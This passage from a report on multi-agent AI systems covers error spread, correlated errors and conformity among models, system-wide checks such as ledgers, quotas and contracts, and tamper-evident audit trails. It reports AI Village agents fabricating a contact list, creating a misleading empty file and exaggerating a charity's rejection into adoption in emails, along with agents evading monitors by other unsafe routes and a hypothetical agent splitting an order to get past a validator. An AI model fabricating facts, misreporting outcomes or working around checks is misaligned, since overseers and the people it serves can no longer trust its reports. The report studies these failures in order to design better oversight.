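More accurate teams were not necessarily more robust to false input. Teams using the largest model were the most accurate in every arrangement when the input was clean, but their accuracy still fell by 21–33 points when the shared input was false. The size of the drop also depended on how the agents were arranged. With one of the smaller models, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in a mesh of interconnected agents, but from 34% to 28% in a team with a feedback loop.

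Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) report much larger figures for the growth of errors in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Their "error amplification" factor is 17.2 for teams whose agents work separately and have their outputs simply joined, 7.8 for teams that debate, and 4.4 for teams with an orchestrator that checks the work.

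The factor of 17.2 estimates, from the text of the traces, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many more results were wrong. Single agents failed at 53.4% of tasks on average and teams of separate agents at 63.0%, or about 1.2 times as many. The amplification factor did not significantly predict performance once the analysis controlled for other measures of coordination. The study supports the claim that teams without a central check contain errors less well, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the measure used.

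### Reviewers that miss the same errors

Adding reviewers reduces the number of missed errors only if the reviewers miss different ones. Suppose three reviewers each miss 10% of errors. If they miss errors independently, all three miss a given error with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If they are identical, they miss the same errors, and the three together still miss 10%.

Even partial overlap removes most of the benefit. Suppose that 5% of errors are invisible to all three reviewers, and that each misses the remaining errors independently, at a rate that brings its total to 10%. That rate is 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%, and the chance that all three miss an error is

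0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053<sup>3</sup> ≈ 5.01%.

This rate is half that of a single reviewer but 50 times that of three independent reviewers. Adding more reviewers with the same blind spot could never bring it below 5%.

Different language models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a second collection, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected from random choice.

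Models from the same company agreed more often in both collections. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A firm that picks the best model from each of three companies may therefore get less variety than it expects.

The 60% figure applies only to questions that both models got wrong, so it does not directly give the share of errors that two reviewers would both miss. Some of the agreement may also come from mistakes in the answer key, since two models that correctly answer a mislabelled question both count as wrong. But Kim, Garg and colleagues also had models mark other models' answers. The judge systematically overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer correct whenever it would have given the same one. It tended to overrate models from its own company especially.

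Correlated errors also weaken majority votes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so on about 14% of questions a model gave the correct answer but the vote did not select it.

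### Agreement under pressure

The models in these comparisons answered separately. In a multi-agent system, models often see one another's answers before giving their own, so models that would have disagreed can make the same mistake.

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, measured this in 23 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The design follows Solomon Asch's psychology experiment, in which people gave up correct judgments when a whole group contradicted them. Each model first answered a question alone. If it was right, the researchers asked it again, this time telling it that other models had given a particular wrong answer. The table shows how often the model switched to that answer.

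| What the model learns about the others | Broad knowledge (MMLU) | Hard science (GPQA) | Factual recall (SimpleQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One other model gives a wrong answer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Most give the same wrong answer, one gives the right one | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| All four give the same wrong answer | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |

Some of these first answers were lucky guesses, so the models had little basis for keeping them. Among the answers that the models had kept against one wrong peer, four wrong peers still overturned 14.7% on broad-knowledge questions and 34.4% on hard science questions. The peers' answers were scripted and the models had to reply at once, so the rates may differ in a real team whose agents can argue or look things up.

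Models conformed most often when they could not check the answer themselves. Across the 57 subjects of the broad-knowledge test, conformity was lowest in the subjects where the models were most accurate. Model size made no measurable difference. In the purchasing example, other agents would probably sway B more easily on a supplier's delivery terms than on a sum it can recalculate.

Telling models to resist their peers can also make them reject corrections that the team needs them to accept. Hussain and Nielbo therefore also measured how often a model that was wrong adopted the right answer from its peers. On broad-knowledge questions, the strongest published method raised the share of correct answers that models kept by 7.9 points but lowered the share of corrections they accepted by 15.3 points. Asking models to work through the problem before answering was the only method that improved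 both, by 7.2 and 9.6 points, and it did so only in subjects where the models could reliably derive the answer. On hard science and factual recall, it had the same trade-off as the other methods.

Whether a model adopts other agents' errors also depends on who those agents appear to be. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open-weight models the same wrong answer from seven peers. The models switched to that answer in 13.3% of cases when the peers had no labels, 16.7% when labels placed them in the model's own group, and 7.6% when labels placed them in a different group. The groups were humans and AI systems, different model families, or simply "blue" and "green".

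A team of models from several companies might therefore conform less, provided the agents know which model wrote each message. However, adding one dissenter from another group can increase conformity, which rose to 21.4% when the wrong majority belonged to the model's own group and one member of the other group gave the right answer. By contrast, Hussain and Nielbo found that an unlabelled dissenter reduced conformity. Reasoning before answering halved the conformity rate for unlabelled peers to 6.7% and removed most of the differences between groups.

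Similar pressure arises when agents respond to each other freely. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a team of forecasting agents in which criticism from peers suppressed a correct minority view. An auditor who read only the team's final forecast would see agreement but not the suppressed view.

### The contact list that never existed

The AI Village, a project run by AI Digest, shows how a false claim can persist for several days. Agents from different companies pursue long-term goals there, each with its own computer and memory, and share a group chat that human visitors can join. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes how the agents organised an event in San Francisco in June 2025. The team included OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

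During the preparations, o3 referred to a mailing list of 93 people, which it had made up, and told Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file and named it as an export of the 93-person list. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contacts, although human visitors repeatedly told them that the list had never existed. Opus tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox but found only the addresses of the agents and the project's help desk. The agents gave up the search, and 23 people came to the event.

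According to AI Digest, o3 invented facts more often than the other agents, which tended to accept claims without question and write them into their memories. The empty file worsened the error because its name seemed to confirm the claim. The file would have passed a check that it existed and had a sensible name.

The error spread even though the agents used models from three companies. Using different models offers some protection when they examine a question separately. Here, the other three agents started from o3's claim that the list existed and looked for its contents instead of asking where it had come from.

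AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes a later case in which a claim also became more exaggerated as it spread. The charity Heifer International turned down a tool that the agents had built to screen people for benefits, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the others that the charity's reply counted as "social proof". The Claude agents repeated this claim in dozens of emails, until Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool. Claude Opus 4.1 had correctly recorded a rejection of its own in its memory, which also held Sonnet's claim, yet its emails too presented Heifer as a supporter.

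GPT-5 sent only seven emails, which showed much the same pattern, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's seven emails stayed truthful. The error therefore spread beyond one company's models but did not reach every agent. Both accounts come from the people who run the project, and each describes a single episode, so they show how an error can spread but not how often it does.

### When teams correct errors

Teams can also outperform a single agent. Kim, Gu and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same total computing budget. On financial analysis, a team with an orchestrator scored 63.1% and a single agent 34.9%, a relative gain of 80.8%. The task divided naturally because one agent could study news and regulation, another company filings, and a third the effects on operations. The orchestrator then combined findings from different sources.

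On a planning task set in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39–70% worse than a single agent. Making an object there takes a few steps, each of which depends on the one before. The teams split this work into looking up the recipe, checking the inventory and crafting the object, then used much of their budget on messages about information that a single agent already had. Averaged over all six kinds of task in the study, teams and single agents performed almost equally.

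The gains also tended to disappear once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. On software engineering, where most of the tested models were above that level, every kind of team did slightly or moderately worse than one agent. The study used models from 2025, and stronger models will pass this threshold on more kinds of task, so a firm cannot assume that a team that once improved its results still does. The study gave teams and single agents equal computing budgets, so it does not rule out larger gains for a firm that spends more on a team than on a single agent.

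## Checks that cover the whole system

To stop the purchasing agents from overspending, the firm can check their combined orders against the budget each time an agent orders, or set spending limits in advance that total no more than the budget. It can also hold the orders and test them together against the original task. Each method takes time or reduces flexibility, and each depends on someone having stated the right rule.

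### Ledgers and quotas

Heng argues that every rule that spans several agents needs an owner, meaning a component that holds all the information the rule refers to and can refuse an action that would break it. The refusal has to come at commit, the moment when an action takes effect. In the purchasing case, the owner could be a central ledger:

1. A asks to spend 6. The ledger finds 10 left, records the 6 and releases the order, all in one indivisible step.
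2. B asks to spend 6. The ledger finds 4 left and refuses.
3. B looks for a cheaper supplier, or O asks the firm for more money.

Fixed quotas protect the same budget without a ledger. Suppose the firm lets A spend up to *q<sub>A</sub>* and B up to *q<sub>B</sub>*, with *q<sub>A</sub>* + *q<sub>B</sub>* = 10. If both agents stay within their quotas, the total cannot exceed 10. The quotas turn one shared limit into two local ones, so each agent's own validator can enforce that agent's limit.

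The disadvantage of quotas is that they are rigid. With quotas of 5 each, the validators refuse both orders for 6, although the budget would cover one. If A's order is for 7 and B's is for 3, a ledger passes both, but equal quotas block A's order and leave 2 of B's quota unspent. O could set quotas of 7 and 3 if the prices were available beforehand. The agents could also transfer unused quota, which requires coordination only when one of them runs short.

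A ledger doesn't strand money in this way, but every order has to wait for it, and purchasing stops if it fails. It also approves orders in the sequence they arrive, so A might buy something minor and leave too little for a part the job requires. B may negotiate with a supplier for several minutes before the ledger rejects the order. Reserving the money before negotiating would avoid this, but no other agent could use it in the meantime.

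### Seeing a limit and enforcing it

A simpler idea is to show every agent how much of a shared limit the team has used. Heng tested this on the planner, executor and verifier that shared a limit of 20 commands. The task came from TeamBench, a benchmark in which the members of an agent team have different permissions.

| Arrangement | Runs over the limit |
|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 |
| Agents see the live total | 4 of 5 |
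| Software refuses the 21st command | 0 of 5 |
| Separate quotas of 14 and 6 | 0 of 5 |

The live total lowered the median number of commands from 70 to 29, still well above the limit of 20. With only five runs per arrangement, the rates are very uncertain. Four overspends in five runs are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 30% to almost 100%. The zero for the enforcing software does not depend on the sample in the same way, because the software blocks the 21st command whatever the agents do.

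The sample matters more for judging whether a hard limit ruins the work. The limit did not ruin it here, as teams under the enforced limit scored 0.874 on task progress, compared with 0.860 for ordinary teams. Teams with quotas scored 0.960, but Heng had switched off another check in those runs, so their score is not cleanly comparable with the others. Obeying the limit did not make the teams good at their work, either. Across this task and two others, only 2 of 15 runs with enforcement passed every test, compared with none of the 15 ordinary runs.

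Dantas and colleagues studied agents that carry out transactions and found that monitoring software blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, but it suggests that a ledger works only if every way of spending money passes through it.

The enforcing software also has to count what the limit applies to. In 27 earlier runs, Heng's software counted entries in an internal record, but the limit that mattered was on the commands agents gave the computer. The software did not change the number of runs that passed, and a later audit found that teams had issued between 22 and 67 commands. A purchasing ledger would have the same defect if it recorded orders but not subscriptions.

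A good check can become outdated when the rules change. Heng simulated 200 purchasing projects in which new rules came into force, such as a requirement for special approval of hazardous goods. Software that kept the old rules accepted 3,961 invalid actions. Software that had the new rules but still read only the old data blocked 2,618 valid actions, because it had no data on whether the approval existed. Software that reviewed which data it needed after every rule change made neither error, at 28% of the cost of reading every available field.

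Heng designed both the enforcing software and the experiments, and the team experiments used a single model. Heng's employer, Tote AI, sells a checkout system for fuel stations and convenience stores, according to Kiosk Marketplace's *Tote.ai launches AI-native POS system for fuel, convenience stores* (2025). That system doesn't control teams of agents, so the commercial interest in these results is less direct than it would be for a company selling software that does.

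### Changes that come undone

A rule can also fail after an action has taken effect. Heng examined this with τ²-bench Telecom, a benchmark in which a phone company's agent and a simulated customer solve a problem together. The agent controls the account and the customer controls the phone. In some runs, Heng silently undid a change the agent had made to the account.

Agents whose software checked each action only when it happened averaged 0.07 over 15 such runs, meaning one succeeded. When the software kept checking whether the change still held, the score was 1.00. The software sent the agent a single notice, and the agent redid the change every time.

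The gap is large because Heng planted the fault that the second program looked for. The result shows how much continued checking helps when a change is later undone, but not how often that happens. Heng also expects any conventional program that rechecks the result to do just as well. In runs where a check at the time of the action covered the relevant rule, both programs prevented every violation, while agents without either program committed 14 violations in 34 runs.

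### Contradictions that are easier to find than to repair

Heng also had agents match terms between vocabularies that describe academic conferences. Each match may look sensible, but a chain of them can equate two different terms in one vocabulary, such as "author" and "author of a paper". When a separate agent handled each pair of vocabularies, 9 of 40 merged results contained this kind of error. Checking each pair separately found none of these errors, but checking the whole network removed them all.

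To repair the faulty chains, the software sent each one to every agent involved, and each agent dropped its own link. This removed 47 matches, although removing nine well-chosen ones would have been enough, and the average accuracy score fell from 0.796 to 0.774. A single agent that saw all the vocabularies left no collisions and scored 0.803, so for tasks of this size the best solution was to give one agent all the work.

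Heng picked the 40 tasks because each contained a potential collision, so 9 in 40 is not a general rate. But the problem is common in practice. Of 45 networks of matches that conventional programs produced between 2018 and 2024, 23 contained at least one collision that no check of a single pair could find.

Heng proves that, for a simplified type of network, finding a contradiction takes little computation but finding the smallest repair is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method for all cases. This is a reason to check changes before committing them, when the software can refuse a change that would create a contradiction instead of having to find a repair later.

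### Contracts between components

A and B come from different companies, which may refuse to route every order through the firm's ledger. The firm can instead ask each provider for an assume-guarantee contract. Let *R<sub>A</sub>* be what A relies on and *G<sub>A</sub>* what it guarantees, and likewise for B. The rule has three premises:

- if *R<sub>A</sub>* holds, A ensures *G<sub>A</sub>*;
- if *R<sub>B</sub>* holds, B ensures *G<sub>B</sub>*;
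- *G<sub>A</sub>* implies *R<sub>B</sub>*.

So if *R<sub>A</sub>* holds, both guarantees hold. A's contract gives *G<sub>A</sub>*, which implies *R<sub>B</sub>*, and B's contract then gives *G<sub>B</sub>*.

In the purchasing case, A relies on a budget of 10 and guarantees to leave at least 4. B relies on having at least 4 and guarantees to spend no more than 4, so the total stays within 10. An order for 6 from B would break B's contract, so B's validator can stop it without information about A's order. Someone still has to check the whole system, but can do so once, at the design stage, by confirming that A's guarantee covers what B relies on.

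Contracts that rely on each other need more care. Suppose A promises to quote prices in euros as long as B does, and B promises to do so as long as A does. If both quote dollars from the start, neither has broken its promise. The firm can close this gap by having each agent promise to use euros in its first message, and in every later message as long as all earlier messages were in euros. The first message in dollars would then break its sender's promise, because every message before it was in euros. So if both agents keep their promises, all messages are in euros.

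These proofs assume that a component always keeps its contract, which nobody can guarantee for a language model. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, therefore attach a probability to each contract. If A keeps its contract with probability *p<sub>A</sub>*, and B keeps its own with probability *p<sub>B|A</sub>* once A has done so, both hold with probability

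*p<sub>A</sub>* × *p<sub>B|A</sub>*.

The firm may know only how often each agent keeps its contract overall, *p<sub>A</sub>* and *p<sub>B</sub>*. The probability that at least one fails is no more than the two failure probabilities added together, so the probability that both contracts hold is at least

*p<sub>A</sub>* + *p<sub>B</sub>* − 1.

For two agents that each keep their contracts 99% of the time, this guarantees that both do so at least 98% of the time. The guarantee falls to 50% for 50 contracts and to zero for 100. Even if failures were independent, all 100 contracts would hold in only 37% of runs.

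Agents that share a model may fail on the same occasions. This helps when every contract has to hold (unlike in a panel of reviewers), because failures that coincide spoil fewer runs than the same number spread out. The true probability that all the contracts hold can therefore be well above the guaranteed one. As Bensalem and colleagues point out, the bound is then still valid but may be too low to justify approving a system that is safe enough.

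To show with 95% confidence that an agent keeps a contract in at least 99% of runs, the firm needs about 300 independent runs without a failure. It cannot count steps instead of runs, because each step in a run depends on the earlier ones. It also has to repeat the measurements whenever the provider changes the model.

Bensalem and colleagues developed their proposal for single agents. Their example is a care robot, and its numbers are illustrative instead of measured. They leave multi-agent systems as an open problem. One agent can lead another to a false belief through messages that each look harmless, and a contract about the user's instructions does not cover those messages. They suggest adding a layer that traces every instruction back to a verified person.

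### Testing the result against the original task

Neither a ledger nor a contract helps if the input is wrong, as when the reading agent misread the delivery charge. A test of the finished result would have compared the order with the supplier's quotation and the firm's original request.

Such a test prevents a loss only if it runs before the orders take effect. A and B could draft their orders, and the software could release them together after comparing them with the quotations and the budget. The firm then has to wait for the slower agent, and a quotation may expire during the wait.

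A final test also covers only what its designers included. In 10 of the runs on τ²-bench Telecom, Heng changed an account figure after the agent had read it. Agents whose software checked only current policy conditions acted on the old figure in all 10 runs, and the benchmark's grader still gave them full marks.

Mathematics has the strictest final test. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether smooth motion in three dimensions could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents an internal AI system's proof that it can. OpenAI also released the proof in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. The work took 10,000 agents 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026).

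The Lean program checks only the final proof, so people can trust the theorem without reviewing what those agents did or told each other. If one agent made a mistake, either the mistake did not reach the proof or the proof would have failed the check. But the check does not show how the agents found the proof or whose ideas they used. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes the result as controversial, and a proof checker cannot settle a dispute over credit.

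Most tasks have no such checker because their goals are not exact. Barke and Murali mention a cooking agent that has to avoid rotten food. If another model decides what counts as rotten, it can make mistakes just as the cooking agent can. Software can check exactly whether spending is within a budget, but checking a goal like "buy suitable parts at a fair price" takes judgment, much like deciding whether food is rotten.

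Exact rules may still be incomplete. In another of Barke and Murali's examples, a rule requires an agent to read an email before answering the sender. The agent reads the email, leaks a password and then answers, which satisfies the rule. The firm could instead list the permitted actions and forbid all others. This would catch the leak but also block any harmless action left off the list.

Errors can also enter when someone translates a rule into a formal language. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which language models translated descriptions into a formal planning language, and only 24.8–34.2% of the translations preserved the original meaning. Newer models may do better, but a person still has to confirm that the formal rule expresses what the firm wants.

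The same applies to a fully checked proof. Lean confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but mathematicians have to confirm that this statement expresses the problem they care about. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) explains that OpenAI's proof concerns a fluid under a smooth outside force. A claim about a fluid without such a force needs a separate proof. Similarly, the firm could have a flawless proof that its orders never total more than 10 and still pay 12, if the formal rule covered the price of the goods but not delivery.

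### Who answers when a rule fails

Naming a rule's owner in advance also settles who has to answer when the rule fails. If one person at the firm is in charge of the ledger, that person has to explain an overspend, whether the ledger approved an order it should have blocked, an order bypassed the ledger, or the rule left out delivery charges.

Contracts divide the task of explaining among several parties. If B spends more than 4 although 4 were available, its provider has to explain why B broke its guarantee. If both agents kept their contracts and the firm still spent more than 10, whoever decided that the contracts were enough to protect the budget has to explain the overspending. For a final test, the explanation must come from whoever wrote the statement that the result had to satisfy. The firm can name all these people before the agents place any orders, even though it cannot yet know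 which orders will together exceed the budget.

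## What an audit trail must record

The person accountable for the purchasing budget can explain an overspend only if the system kept the right evidence. *NovaFabric* (2026), which presents a recorder for AI agents, lists what people ask after an incident: what the agent did, whether they can trust the record, whether they can inspect or reproduce the run, and what changed. When several agents were involved, an investigator also needs to know what each had seen and on whose authority it acted.

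### From questions to fields

Each entry in the trail must identify the running copy of the agent that acted, because a firm may run several copies of the same agent at once. It must also record the versions of the model, the prompt and the tools. A provider can change a model without notice, so the same agent may behave differently a week later.

What the agent had seen includes its full input, such as instructions, messages and documents, and the version of any shared data it read.

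Because authority passes along a chain, the entry should record the agent that delegated the task, the limits that agent set and the principal it was acting for. If a person approved the action, the entry should also identify that person and record the approval request the software showed them.

The entry has to record both the action the model proposed and the action the software carried out to show what changed, since a program between the two may alter or block the proposed action. It also has to include the supplier's response, because an order that the supplier rejected costs nothing.

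*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) puts most of this into eight fields: the proposed action, the policy checks, any human approval, the action carried out, its effects, the sources the agent used, the software versions, and the delegation. The entry below for A's order roughly follows this format, with some additions and invented details.

| Field | Entry for A's order |
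|---|---|
| Event | Number 14 in the run for job 27, at 10:02:11 |
| Agent instance | Purchasing agent A, running copy 3 |
| Versions | Model 5.1, prompt 12, ordering tool 2.0 |
| Principal | The firm, through its head of purchasing |
| Delegating agent | O, in event 9, which allowed A to buy pumps for job 27 |
| Human approval | None required |
| Full input | O's instructions and the supplier's quotation, stored separately |
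| Shared data read | Budget, version 1: limit 10, spent 0 |
| Full output | Proposal to order pumps for 6 |
| Check and verdict | "No order above 10": compared 6 with 10, passed |
| What the check assumed | Nobody else is spending from this budget |
| System-level rule | "All orders for the job total at most 10": not checked |
| Tool call | Order sent to supplier, price 6 |
| Result | Supplier accepted; budget now at version 2, spent 6 |
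| Link | Hash of event 13 |

B's entry would also show that B read version 1 of the budget. If B ordered after A did, an investigator could see that B relied on an outdated figure and that neither validator compared the total with the limit. The entry refers to earlier events by number as well as by time because clocks on different machines can differ.

### What a log of passed checks leaves out

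If the firm had kept only the checks and their verdicts, the log would contain two identical lines reading "6 is at most 10: passed". Both lines are true, but they do not show that each check assumed the full budget was available, or that no check covered the total.

To show which rules went unchecked, an audit trail needs a list of the system-level rules that apply to the job. The software can compare this list with the checks that ran and mark the remaining rules "not checked". Without these marks, a missing verdict could mean that nobody ran the check or that nobody recorded the result. Nian and colleagues describe the same ambiguity for whole phases of a run, such as approvals and retries. They suggest that systems may have to record explicitly when each phase starts and ends, and treat this as an open problem.

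A log of passed checks also omits failed attempts. Suppose A first tries to order goods for 12, and its validator blocks the order because it exceeds 10. A then splits the purchase into two orders of 6, which both pass. These orders look ordinary unless the log also includes the blocked attempt, which gives a reviewer reason to suspect that A worked around the rule.

According to Nian and colleagues, an auditor who applies a rule to a record can reach three results: the system complied, the system violated the rule, or the record does not allow a decision. They prove that the third result is unavoidable if the rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains. For example, suppose the firm requires agents to read the latest version of the budget before they order. If its log format has no place for the version, no auditor can decide from the log whether B complied, however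 many entries the log contains. A firm should therefore write its rules before it chooses its log format.

### Hash chains, signatures and anchors

Anyone who can edit a log can remove the evidence against themselves. Most agents write to a simple log file that malicious tools can overwrite, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). Software can prevent some of this tampering by allowing only additions to the file, but the firm's administrators may be able to lift that restriction.

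A hash chain makes changes to an audit trail visible. A hash function turns any text into a short code, its hash. Even a small change to the text gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

1. The recorder writes A's order for 6 as entry 1 and computes its hash.
2. It copies this hash into entry 2, which contains B's order, and computes the hash of entry 2. That hash now depends on both entries.
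3. It copies the hash of entry 2 into entry 3, and continues in this way.
4. Later, someone changes A's order in entry 1 from 6 to 4.
5. An auditor recomputes the hash of entry 1 and finds that it no longer matches the copy in entry 2.

The person who made the change could update the copy in entry 2 as well. But that changes the hash of entry 2, so they would also have to update every later entry. A computer can do this quickly, so the chain exposes a complete rewrite only if somebody else holds a hash from the original log.

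Digital signatures add evidence about who wrote an entry. The writer uses a secret key to produce a code that anyone can check with a matching public key. If B's provider signs every entry that B sends, the provider cannot easily deny later that B sent them. But a signature cannot show that an entry is true or who was using the key. If the firm holds the only key used to sign the log, it can rewrite the log and sign it again.

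Outside anchoring makes it possible to detect such a rewrite. At regular intervals, the firm publishes a hash that depends on the whole log so far in a place it cannot alter. Bindschaedler and colleagues group entries into batches. Their software hashes the entries of batch *t*, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash *M<sub>t</sub>* remains, called the Merkle root. It then combines *M<sub>t</sub>* with the result for the previous batch:

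*R<sub>t</sub>* = *H*(*M<sub>t</sub>*, *R<sub>t−1</sub>*),

where *H* is the hash function. The software publishes *R<sub>t</sub>* on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. The pairing saves work later, because the firm can prove that an entry belongs to a batch of 100 by showing 7 other hashes instead of the whole batch.

| Protection | What it can reveal | What it cannot show |
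|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | A changed, deleted or moved entry | A complete rewrite, unless someone else holds an original hash |
| Signature | Which key signed an entry, and any later change to it | Whether the entry is true, or who used the key |
| Outside anchor | A rewrite of entries that the anchor covers | Changes made before the next anchor, or the content of entries the firm has lost |

None of these methods can show that every event reached the recorder. If A can also order through a supplier's website, an intact log may still lack an order. The firm can find some omissions by comparing the log with records it does not control, such as suppliers' invoices. It can also make the recorder harder to bypass by giving the password for placing orders only to a program that records every order.

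Trusted hardware can help when an outsider doubts the operator's software. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares an operator's log to an aircraft crew's logbook. A flight recorder is more trustworthy because its manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator opens it. Similarly, a chip that the operator did not build can measure the software on a machine, so that an outsider can check whether the recording program is genuine. Even a genuine program can receive false information, though.

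### Measurements of Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured their recorder mainly on simulated logs of up to 10,000 events. Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds and used 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. Closing a batch of 100 events took about 30 milliseconds, not counting the time to send the anchor to the blockchain. These delays hardly matter, because a language model typically takes a second or more to respond.

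The cost of anchoring depends mostly on the choice of blockchain. Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 costs an estimated $6,885 on the main Ethereum network and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. If the agents produce one event per second, someone who takes over the machine can rewrite at most about the last 100 seconds of events undetected. Batches of 10 shorten this to about 10 seconds and raise the estimated cost on the cheaper network to $22.95.

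The researchers then tampered with a log at ten positions. By itself, the hash chain exposed nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It did not expose the change to the final entry, because no later entry contained that entry's hash, but adding Merkle roots did. The researchers also wrote an alternative version of the log with correct hashes throughout, which only anchoring exposed. This last test matters most in a dispute between the firm and a provider, because whoever controls a log can recompute all its hashes.

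Named fields also made it easier to find the right entries. In one simulated incident, a text search for policy checks returned 79 entries and one for delegations returned 13, but only one entry in each set was relevant. Searches of the named fields returned only the relevant entries. The researchers designed both the incidents and the searches, so the result does not show how much the fields would help real investigators. They also timed the recorder on 38 events from five real runs of a coding agent, but those runs contained no delegations or approvals, which are essential for tracing authority in a multi-agent system.

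Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a public blockchain is worth using when the parties to a dispute have not agreed on a neutral third party. They consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. Firms that have agreed on an auditor may find a timestamping service simpler. The purchasing firm and B's provider have less reason to use a blockchain because they have a contract. They would have to agree anyway on who keeps the full entries and when to disclose them, and could choose a timestamping service at the same time.

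### Decisions made before the run

A record of the run shows that A's validator allowed any order up to 10, but not who chose that rule or why. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a three-layer trail that covers such decisions, from the choice and training of a model to its deployment and later changes.

The *capture* layer collects events from two sources. Software logs technical events, such as the deployment of a new model version or a change to a prompt. People record approvals, exceptions to normal controls, and formal statements, such as those about licences. Each of these human entries includes who made the decision, why, and which systems it concerns. If the head of purchasing let A and B share a budget without a ledger for one month, the trail would contain an exception with an end date.

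The *store* layer keeps the events in an append-only hash chain. Firms that will not share their full logs can exchange signed pointers, each of which identifies an entry in another firm's log and reveals only a few harmless fields. B's provider could use one to confirm which model version B ran while keeping its training records private.

The *use* layer lets auditors check the chain, reconstruct a system's history, compare versions and export evidence. The audit system can log these exports so the firm knows who inspected what. It can also enforce an order of events, for example by requiring approval before any deployment.

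Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source version to show that the design fits into existing software. They leave to future research how auditors would use such trails and whether the trails change anyone's behaviour. They also stress that a trail establishes the sequence of events but not causation. If someone changed B's prompt on Monday and B overspent on Tuesday, the change may have caused the overspending, but the dates alone do not prove it.

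As Nian and colleagues point out, this scheme records events in the life of a model but not the tool calls and handoffs of a single run. Agent Flight Recorder covers those, so a firm needs both kinds of record.

### What current tools record

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes conventions for recording what software does. It divides a run into *spans*, each covering one operation, such as a model call. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists fields for an agent's identifier, name and version, and for the model that replied. The document has no dedicated field for the principal, the delegating agent or the result of a check, although developers can add fields. The way spans nest may show which agent called which.

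OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* advises against recording instructions, inputs and outputs by default, because they may be large or sensitive. Recording the arguments and results of tool calls is also optional. With the default settings, an investigator might see that agent A called the ordering tool but not what it ordered, at what price, or how the supplier responded.

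These conventions are still under development. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August.

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, records more. According to its documentation page *Tracing*, it traces model outputs, tool calls, handoffs and guardrails by default. The traces include the content of inputs, outputs and tool calls unless a developer switches this off, according to the training provider Panaversity. Firms cannot use the built-in tracing if their agreement forbids OpenAI to retain their data. OpenAI's input and output checks may also skip agents in the middle of a chain, so there may be no verdict on those agents to record.

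Anthropic says its engineers added full tracing to its multi-agent research system to find out why agents failed. They monitor patterns in the agents' decisions and interactions, but not the contents of individual conversations. This protects users' privacy, but the patterns would probably not reveal a mistake like the misread delivery charge, which can be found only by reading the quotation.

Bindschaedler and colleagues note that popular tracing tools such as LangSmith and Langfuse assume that the operator is cooperative and can change the logs. The EU's AI Act requires certain systems to log events automatically, but it does not prescribe hash chains or anchoring.

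A project at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addresses how to tie actions to people. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (February 2026) asked the public how agents could keep tamper-proof logs of their actions and intent, and how to trace each action back to a human authorisation. The standards they list could supply several fields of A's entry. For example, SPIFFE gives each running program a cryptographic identity, and OAuth issues tokens that state what a program may do. The listed standards all concern identity, access or connections to tools, so none specifies what an audit log should contain.

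NIST received over 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, still invites comments on its web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and offers no practice guide there yet. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the US government's new term for AI.) The project will start with agents inside organisations and leave out external agents from untrusted sources, so it may not help a firm whose agents deal with the agents of unknown sellers.

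Because tools differ so much, Nian and colleagues propose that every agent system come with an Auditability Card, a short disclosure that answers six questions:

1. Which actions does the system record?
2. Which phases of a run does the record cover?
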